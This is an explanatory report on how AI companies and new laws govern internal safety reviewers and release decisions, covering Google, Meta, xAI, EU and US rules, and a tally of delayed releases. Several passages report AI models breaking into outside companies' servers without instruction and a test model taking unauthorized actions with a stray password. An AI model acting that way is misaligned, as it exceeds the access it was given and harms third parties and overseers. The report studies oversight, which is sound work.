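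The framework has two kinds of threshold. A model reaches a Critical Capability Level if it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards, for example by helping people with few resources to build a biological weapon. In April 2026, Google added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. For a model above a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

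Google assesses a new model fully before its first external release. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, so small improvements count together. Suppose a fully assessed model completes 40% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and each of five updates adds four percentage points. The fifth update is only four points better than the fourth, but Google has to consider the full 20-point gain. It can still decide that this gain doesn't undermine its earlier reasons, so the rule's effect depends heavily on who makes that judgment.

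Google's rules for internal use depend on the danger. For misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, Google requires approval only before external release. For models that might undermine human control or greatly speed up AI research, it also requires approval before "high-risk" internal uses, such as building the company's security infrastructure. The previous version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), referred to "large scale" internal use. The new wording is better, because three engineers who let a model rewrite the company's access controls could do more damage than 10,000 employees who use it to summarize meetings. However, Google ties the full assessment to the first external release, so staff could in principle use a model for high-risk work before the company has established whether it has crossed a threshold.

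Reviewers could also find it hard to base an objection on Google's framework, because it leaves the company a lot of discretion. When Google judges the risk of misuse, it may take into account that a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic requires its board and its trust to approve this kind of argument when it plays a major role in a decision, but Google's framework has no such requirement. Google also writes that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", which a launch manager could cite against a cautious reviewer.

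The April 2026 version was the first to include a section on governance, which is only one paragraph long. In it, Google says that it has clearly allocated responsibility for risk and that its legal, compliance and safety reviews have "escalation procedures", but it does not describe those procedures. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomed the new thresholds and stronger security but called the governance section thin. It also criticized the framework's reliance on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

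In a July interview for Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, made a clearer promise than the framework does. If a model were reaching a critical level and Google lacked appropriate safeguards, she said, "then we would not be launching". She added that this had not happened yet. OpenAI's equivalent promise became hard to keep in August, with Astra.

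### Moving the safety staff into DeepMind and out again

In April 2024, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving some of its responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In August 2026, it decided to move a safety team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy.

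The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers and studying how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says team members were worried because they expected to have less access to the work of Gemini's developers and so to know less about which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports concerns about the team's independence and its ability to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

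Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would help them better inform the safety of its models. One argument for the move, which bank regulators would recognize, is that a tester outside DeepMind no longer depends on DeepMind's managers for a promotion.

But the team will now depend on a division with a different stake in the results. Its lobbyists have to persuade governments that Google's models are safe, and a written warning from the company's own testers makes that harder. When Google put Gennai's team in global affairs in 2022, some members feared they would protect Google more than its users. A separate reporting line to Alphabet's board would make the testers independent of both the developers and the lobbyists.

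The loss of access may be the bigger problem. JPMorgan's validators were independent of the traders and still missed the spreadsheet error. Google's testers could make the same kind of mistake if they see a model only when its developers are ready to show it. The effect of the move will depend on whether the testers keep their access to early versions of Gemini and to the Launch Review forum, and Google's public statement doesn't settle either question.

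The move was part of a larger change. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stopped running the laboratory that August. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he wrote that he would work on strategic and global questions about AGI and advise the new leaders. Koray Kavukcuoglu now leads the laboratory while remaining Google's chief AI architect. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from DeepMind's London base to Google's headquarters in California and that the laboratory was losing some independence. Engineers may not be well placed to judge the effect on release decisions, but the forum that approves Gemini models belongs to DeepMind and will probably find it harder to refuse a launch that headquarters wants if DeepMind is less independent.

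### Meta's automated risk reviews

For years, Meta's product teams needed human risk reviewers to approve important changes to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp before release. In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

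Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still review new and complex issues. But NPR reported that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Automation could help reviewers if it works as Meta described. Reviewers who no longer have to read 900 routine proposals can spend ten times as long on the remaining 100. But choosing those 100 is difficult. If the product team's own answers determine whether a person looks at a proposal, a team in a hurry has a reason to describe its product as routine, and even an honest team may not recognize an unfamiliar danger. Meta could check for this by having people review a random sample of the automated approvals. If they reviewed 300 and found no serious mistakes, Meta could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the approvals were seriously wrong.

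NPR's report concerned changes to products, so it doesn't establish how Meta approves frontier models. In the safety framework it published in February 2025, Meta promised not to release a model it rated high-risk until it had reduced the risk, and to stop developing one it rated critical-risk. It left the release decision to a leadership team. The framework did not give any individual reviewer a veto or specify what would happen if the experts who assessed a model disagreed with the leaders.

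A review before release would also miss some of the danger. Blueprint for Free Speech reports that in July 2026 models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' servers without anyone telling them to. OpenAI responded to its incident with new controls on research. Meta's reviewers would need similar powers over tests and internal use, which a product launch questionnaire doesn't give them.

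### xAI's small safety team

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develops the Grok models. In its August 2025 risk framework, the company planned to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers. A named person is easier to hold responsible than an unnamed governance function, but responsibility for reducing a risk is not the same as authority to refuse a release. xAI did not give its risk owners a veto in the framework.

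The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Reading 1,000 test transcripts at three minutes each takes 50 hours, which is more than 40% of a working week for a team of three. The team would also have to design the tests, check the safeguards and argue with the people who want to launch.

In January 2026, people were using Grok to make sexualized images of women and children from ordinary photographs. CNN reported that several members of xAI's safety staff had left in the preceding weeks, and that Musk had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok that he considered excessive. The reporting relied partly on anonymous sources, and the departures may not have caused Grok's safeguards to fail. But if the chief executive wants fewer restrictions, reviewers who take an objection to him are unlikely to succeed.

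Musk's social network X, where many of the images appeared, first limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers. It later said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By the end of the month, regulators in Britain and the European Union had opened investigations. The danger was foreseeable because "nudify" apps had existed for years, and even a small team could have tested for it in an afternoon. The public record doesn't establish whether anyone at xAI ran such a test before the release or had the authority to delay the feature if it failed.

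## Laws and bills that could back internal reviewers

Safety reviewers at AI companies rely largely on policies that their own managers wrote and can rewrite. Bank validators also had outside examiners, who could ask whether the validators had enough staff and whether the board heard their objections. An AI law could give safety reviewers similar support if it required developers to have them, fund them and give them access to the board, and had an outside body check that developers did so.

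By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union already had one, and members of Congress were working on several bills. Most of these laws and bills concern what a company must publish or let outsiders inspect, and they give less help to an internal reviewer whom a launch manager has overruled.

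### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are those large enough to affect society as a whole. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do this. Companies may sign the code or comply with the act by other means, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance.

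The code is closer to the old bank guidance than any other rule already in force. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for managing systemic risk and give those who hold it enough staff, money, information and computing power. Access to information would matter a good deal to reviewers such as the testers Google moved out of DeepMind.

The code also gives risk staff a route to the board. A company has to make someone, such as a chief audit executive, responsible for giving the directors or another independent body assurance about how it manages risk, with support from internal audit or an equivalent unit. A smaller company can have its directors assess its risk management themselves.

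Signatories also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". Possible signs are that staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk, risk assessors have "sufficient independence", and employees say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. These are close to what the bank regulators meant by incentives and influence. But the code lists them only as examples, so a company that lacks one of them can still argue that its culture is healthy.

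The company decides whether a risk is acceptable. If it judges a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess the model. It must also record the key decisions in its risk assessments and show them to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request. A reviewer's written objection, and management's reasons for overruling it, would probably belong in those records.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $2 billion, based on its revenue pace in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI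 and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems during tests. Investigators could use the records to find out whether anyone at either company had objected to how it ran those tests. The investigations would come too late to affect the tests, but managers who expect such questions have a reason to take future objections seriously.

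### State laws and whistleblowers

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) has been in effect since January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), it requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report before offering a new frontier model to others, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. A large developer's framework must describe the internal governance that ensures people follow it, but the developer chooses that governance and could give its reviewers a veto or only an advisory role.

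Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A bigger weakness is that nobody routinely checks whether developers follow their frameworks. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

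This makes whistleblowers important to the scheme. The act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes most internal safety reviewers. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

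Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. This provides a route to the board, but a report filed just after a quarterly briefing might not reach the directors for three months.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still called the law a step forward, partly because it protects internal reporting and requires companies to tell workers about their rights. But employees can have difficulty knowing whether their company is large enough to be covered. The law applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly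 known in January 2026 to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI was also known to exceed the revenue threshold. A reviewer at another company would have needed inside knowledge of its training runs to know which protections applied.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It also deals mainly with safety frameworks and incident reports. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and has staff who know how to ask a bank what happened to a validator's findings. The act doesn't require developers to give reviewers any particular power, so whether the new office asks AI developers the same question will depend on how it interprets its job.

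### The bills in Congress

Among the federal proposals, the July version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) had the most detailed provisions on a company's own safety staff. Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they review test results before they release a model or use it internally. It also would have had an outside auditor assess the company's internal controls every year, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the framework.

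The July text did not define "empowerment," so an auditor could check only that the head of safety's job description mentions authority. A more demanding auditor could ask how often that person had recommended a delay and what management did next, much as the bank regulators suggested in 2011.

The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization would have access to staff and unredacted records, review internal use as well as releases, and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the company and the government at the same time, so a manager couldn't soften the findings first, as a Google manager reportedly did before the launch of Bard.

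The arrangement had two weak points. The developer would choose and pay its own verifier, although the Commerce Department could revoke the license of a verifier that lost its independence. The bill also treated a catastrophic risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed it. A launch manager can nearly always describe large benefits, and a safety reviewer would find them hard to dispute.

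*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). It would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verifiers would do the assessments. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

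The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, said that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. An internal reviewer could use this liability to persuade a chief financial officer, because a written warning would then also be a forecast of what the company might have to pay.

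MONITOR and SAFE therefore rely mainly on reviewers who don't work for the developer, so that an employee doesn't have to refuse a launch the chief executive wants. But outsiders will usually know less about a model than the people who have tested it for months, so they would do better if internal reviewers could speak to them freely.

Dario Amodei also proposed evaluators inside the companies in his November essay, along with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Under his plan, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait could help internal reviewers more than any new title would, because it would give them two or three months instead of the one week OpenAI allowed for GPT-4o.

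Anthropic had been circulating a much milder bill only weeks earlier. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the leaked draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it even harder legally to stop a dangerous release. After safety advocates objected, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

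A federal law could also affect reviewers in California by replacing their state's law. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft that preceded FRONTIER, included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The draft could have overridden the three state laws on frontier developers, though it included its own whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). None of the three bills now under consideration would override stronger state laws.

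### The day management overrules an objection

Suppose the model that took unauthorized actions in 30 of 1,000 test tasks is still ten days from launch. The reviewer has submitted a written recommendation to delay, and the chief executive has rejected it in writing. The reviewer's options that day depend on which law applies.

| Law or proposal | What the reviewer can do that day | What happens to the launch |
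|---|---|---|
| EU code | Tell the AI Office, which can ask for the company's records | Goes ahead unless the Commission steps in |
| California's SB 53 | Report to the attorney general or through the anonymous channel, if the danger or breach is serious enough | Goes ahead; penalties may follow |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing under the act until January 2027 | Goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Show the objection to the licensed verifier | Goes ahead unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order |
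| MONITOR Act | Show the objection to the verifier before the government decides | Waits for government approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Show the objection to the government evaluators in the building | Goes ahead unless the model fails the standards or the Secretary blocks it |
| Amodei's plan | Show the objection to the evaluators in the building | Depends on the powers Congress gives the government |

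Only the EU and California rules were in force in early December 2026, and neither would stop the launch automatically. California's rules might not protect the reviewer from retaliation. A model that uses a stray password in 3% of tests is a problem, but it is hard to show from this result alone that the model could injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

The reviewer is in a much better position if the company has promised in its framework not to release a model that takes unauthorized actions in more than 1% of tests. A company that overruled the objection would then appear to be breaching its framework, and the reviewer could report the breach with legal protection. If the company had promised only to "carefully consider" such results, there would probably be no breach to report. SB 53 therefore helps reviewers more at companies that make specific promises, which gives companies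 a reason to avoid making them.

The EU code is less restrictive about what a person can report, since it requires only reasonable grounds to believe that information about a systemic risk is true. Under the code, one sign of a healthy culture is that the company doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives such information to the authorities. A separate EU directive protects whistleblowers by law.

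Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the deadlines for reporting and responding to a verifier's change of view would not delay a launch. If the verifier concluded ten days before the launch that its earlier favorable report no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the company and the government, leaving three days before the launch. The company could then take another 21 days to send the government its full response, by which time the model would have been public for 18 days.

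The process would be faster in an emergency. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and an order suspending the model would take effect as soon as the company received it. But the bill used nearly the same definition of catastrophe as SB 53, so the 30 failed tests probably wouldn't be enough.

MONITOR has the strongest default because a model stays off the market unless the government approves it. But this default gives an internal reviewer little help if troubling test results come in after approval. Requiring developers to send any overruled objection to the regulator within 24 hours, before or after approval, would help under all of these proposals and require no new reviewers.

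### The industry's objections

Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Companies usually complain that such laws are burdensome. Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. A developer that sells worldwide may also have to describe the same safeguards in four different formats for the EU, California, New York and the US federal government.

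To address complaints about fees, paperwork and delay, these laws and bills exempt smaller companies. The July FRONTIER Act would require a company to have a licensed verifier only if it had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If verification cost a company at that threshold $20 million a year, that would be 0.6% of its annual AI development spending. A delayed launch could cost far more, so the exemption answers complaints about fees and paperwork better than complaints about delay.

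Secrecy is a harder problem, because an outsider with unredacted access to a company's safeguards learns how someone might defeat them, and each additional person who knows is another target for spies. Anthropic has narrowed the group of employees who can read its full Risk Reports. The July bill therefore let developers make their annual auditors read sensitive material on company premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. Companies could redact trade secrets from the public version, but the government could see the full text and review redactions that seemed too broad. California also exempts employees' reports and companies' summaries of internal risks from its public records law, according to CalMatters.

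These protections seem adequate for most of what a reviewer would want to report. A reviewer could tell the government that the head of safety recommended a delay and the chief executive refused, without revealing the details of the model's safeguards.

Supporters of binding rules also argue that companies have already had the chance to act voluntarily. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for government standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before internal and external deployment. They also said whistleblower protection deserved attention, but did not ask Congress to give companies' own reviewers any power over a release.

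The government would need the capacity to place evaluators inside AI companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls too small to assess models systematically. If the SAFE AI Act put ten evaluators in each of five companies at $400,000 each, their pay alone would cost $20 million, more than CAISI's entire budget. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same difficulty about a federal plan from OpenAI, since government control over releases would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out.

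Congress can raise the budget, but hiring takes time, and Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. The White House has moved faster. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Auditors who arrive that month will have little time to find a company's worst problems on their own, so they could start by asking its safety reviewers which objections management overruled.

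## How often internal review has stopped a release

AI companies seldom say who asked for a delay, so any count of the releases that safety reviewers have stopped has to rely on announcements, leaks and court testimony. These sources document at least 13 cases of two kinds between 2019 and early December 2026. In some, safety or security concerns held back, limited or ended a release. In others, a company released a product despite warnings against it or doubts from people who had examined it.

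| Product | Date | Outcome | Who decided | Objection on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Full model delayed nine months | OpenAI | No |
| Google image generators and voice software | Before Bard | Stopped | Google's review team | Yes |
| GPT-4 in Bing, India | 2022 | Tested on users before the safety board approved it | Microsoft | Reportedly, from OpenAI |
| Bing chatbot | February 2023 | Released despite warnings | Microsoft | Yes |
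| Bard | March 2023 | Released over an objection | Google's senior leaders | Yes |
| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | Released despite testers' unease, then withdrawn | OpenAI | Yes, but vague |
| gpt-oss (open-weight) | July 2025 | Delayed about three and a half weeks | OpenAI | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Restricted to selected partners | Anthropic | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 2026 | Withdrawn after release | US Commerce Department | No |
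| GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | Restricted for 13 days | OpenAI, at the White House's request | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | Delayed until September 3 | OpenAI | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Cancelled | OpenAI | Yes, from researchers |
| Anthropic's next frontier model | November 2026 | Delayed six weeks | Anthropic | No |

The table omits the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 because, although employees complained that the tests were rushed, there is no report that anyone recommended against the launch. It also omits pauses in training, because they delayed future models rather than a particular release. Examples include the pause described in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) and another that OpenAI began in late September, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

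In seven of the 13 cases, a company held back, limited or dropped a product on its own initiative. Only two of those seven have an objection on record, compared with all four cases in which the company released the product anyway. This doesn't mean reviewers usually lose, because a reviewer who is overruled has a reason to talk to a journalist, while a company that agrees with its reviewers can announce the decision as its own.

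### GPT-2 and a delay without a condition

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but did not release the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It published a much smaller version instead, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explains that the staged release gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

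OpenAI set no condition for ending the delay and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it listed factors it was weighing, including how easily people could produce coherent text with each version, how soon others might build something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses.

The evidence in November was mixed. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model, and the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But another group of partners had found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. A reviewer who wanted to wait longer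 could have cited the propaganda risk and the detector's limits, and OpenAI had no rule for deciding which results should count most.

It is hard to call OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 a reviewer's decision. People who had built the model and people who worked on policy helped write the February announcement, and there is no sign that a separate body had to approve the release. OpenAI also had no commercial product to delay. Hugging Face was cautious too, and decided not to release the large GPT-2 model in its own demo, according to OpenAI.

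### The open-weight model

In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed a model that OpenAI had planned to release the following week. The model was open-weight, so anyone would be able to download its weights and run or alter it. Altman wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests because, once the weights were out, "they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on August 5.

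The main danger was that someone would retrain the model to remove its safeguards and improve its dangerous skills. OpenAI's staff therefore retrained the model as an attacker might, a method called adversarial fine-tuning, and tested the result. According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High threshold for biological and chemical risks or for cybersecurity.

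The reason given for the delay is plausible, but it may not have been the only one. Aidan Clark, who led the project, wrote that the team wanted a model it was "proud of along every axis", which could include quality as well as safety. OpenAI had also postponed the model in June, when Altman hinted at something "unexpected and quite amazing". No public account mentions a reviewer who asked for the July delay.

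### GPT-5.6 and the White House

OpenAI spent about a month previewing GPT-5.6 to the US government before the model's planned launch in June 2026. The company had concluded that the model was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology nevertheless asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of partners. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

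About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on June 26. OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions before the public launch on July 9.

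The White House denied that it had held anything back. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release their models. President Trump's executive order of June 2 rules out mandatory licensing. OpenAI also described the limits as voluntary, but it had reason to take the request seriously. Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the ban but had to take both models offline.

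OpenAI had found GPT-5.6 acceptable and was ready to offer it more widely, but the government wanted more caution. The case therefore does not count in favor of OpenAI's internal reviewers.

### The count and the number of releases

The rate at which internal review has stopped releases depends on what counts as a release. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, which could count as one, two or three releases.

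OpenAI made at least 16 releases between March 2023 and November 2026, counting models launched together as one release and excluding minor updates: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, gpt-oss, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and GPT-6.2 Astra. It delayed two of them, gpt-oss and GPT-6 Astra, on its own initiative, and cancelled another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Including the cancelled model, OpenAI delayed or cancelled three of 17, or about 18%.

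This rate is higher than one might expect, but it is probably a poor guide to OpenAI's usual practice. The table has no such case for the seven models from GPT-4 to o3, although OpenAI initially withheld some of GPT-4o's features. Two of the three cases came within two months of each other in 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. GPT-6.1 Astra is the only cancelled frontier model in the table, and Zeff called its cancellation "a rare case" for a major developer.

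On the same basis, Anthropic had made at least ten releases by the end of February 2026, and Google at least seven from Bard to the end of 2025. The three companies together made more than 30 releases, and for most of these releases outsiders know of no serious dispute over whether to launch.

### Why a low count is ambiguous

Safety reviewers at AI companies, like validators at banks, may rarely block anything, either because developers fix problems before a tough review or because the reviewers lack the power to block. The two cases can look almost identical from outside.

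Suppose a strong release gate blocks 2% of releases and a weak one blocks 0.5%. If releases are independent, the probability of 30 in a row without a block is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55, with the strong gate and 0.995³⁰, or about 0.86, with the weak one. For someone who initially thought the two equally likely, such a run raises the probability that the gate is weak only from 50% to about 61%. The odds in favor of a weak gate would reach ten to one after roughly 150 releases without a block.

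A single block is only slightly more informative. The probability of exactly one block in 30 releases is about 0.33 with the strong gate and 0.13 with the weak one. Someone who started at even odds would then put the chance of a strong gate at about 72%.

Even these figures are based on the assumption that a strong gate blocks more often than a weak one, which may be wrong. Suppose 10% of new models have a serious fault. At one company, developers who expect a tough review fix nine out of ten of these models before submitting them, and the reviewers block the rest. At another company, the developers fix none and the reviewers block only one faulty model in ten. Both companies block 1% of their models, but the first releases no faulty models, while 9% of the models the second develops are released with a serious fault. An outsider couldn't tell these companies apart by their block rates, however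 many releases there were.

Models have also become much better at hacking, so a reviewer in 2026 had more reason to block a model for its hacking skills than a reviewer in 2023. Six of the 13 cases date from April 2026 or later. This increase could mean that reviewers have gained power, but more dangerous models would produce it even if reviewers' powers had stayed the same.

### Holds that outsiders never hear about

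The true number of holds is probably higher than the public count. A company that has not announced a launch date can delay a model for a month without telling anyone. The delay of gpt-oss became public because OpenAI had said when it planned to release the model. Even when a company explains a delay, it can give a reason such as "more testing", which might refer to a dangerous capability or an ordinary software bug.

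Companies may also exaggerate the part safety plays in a delay, because safety sounds like a more responsible reason than a disappointing model or a shortage of computing power. The count could therefore miss holds that companies kept private and include announced ones that had other causes.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has had the authority to delay a release since 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent board committee. In November 2025 its chair, Zico Kolter, described this power a little more weakly, as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

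There has been no known public answer since then. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold details of a dangerous capability, but a weaker reason to withhold a yearly total of stopped releases. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien that the committee's commitments could be a big deal or "just be the words on paper", and that nobody yet knew which.

### What reviewers managed to change

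The bank regulators' test of influence is more useful than a count of blocked releases because it includes cases where reviewers got a model or its use changed before launch. It can also distinguish the two imaginary companies with the same block rate, if someone records the faults developers fix when they expect a tough review.

The best public evidence of this kind for a frontier developer comes from gpt-oss, though the reviewers were outsiders. OpenAI invited METR and others to examine its adversarial fine-tuning. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and then checked what OpenAI had done:

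| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 |
| More tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI counted nine. METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth partly addressed, so OpenAI seems to have taken the most important criticism seriously. One urgent recommendation concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not beaten the expert baseline. METR asked for further checks, and OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI fixed the test and reran all the models. The reviewers' advice probably made the models look less dangerous in this case, but it still improved the evidence.

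OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to provide clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached High capability. It first said that it decided through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, the company said it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how close gpt-oss came to failing.

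A score of eight or nine out of 17 is also a weaker measure of influence than it might seem, because OpenAI considered only recommendations it could implement within 14 business days. METR reviewed the tests and did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model. It also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the company's research, though it says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) confirms that the company reviews and approves such publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

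Still, OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others. It doesn't promise to do this for advice from its own Safety Advisory Group.

Anthropic was similarly open about its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. But it keeps most staff objections to its Risk Reports private, so outsiders can't calculate how often management acts on those objections.

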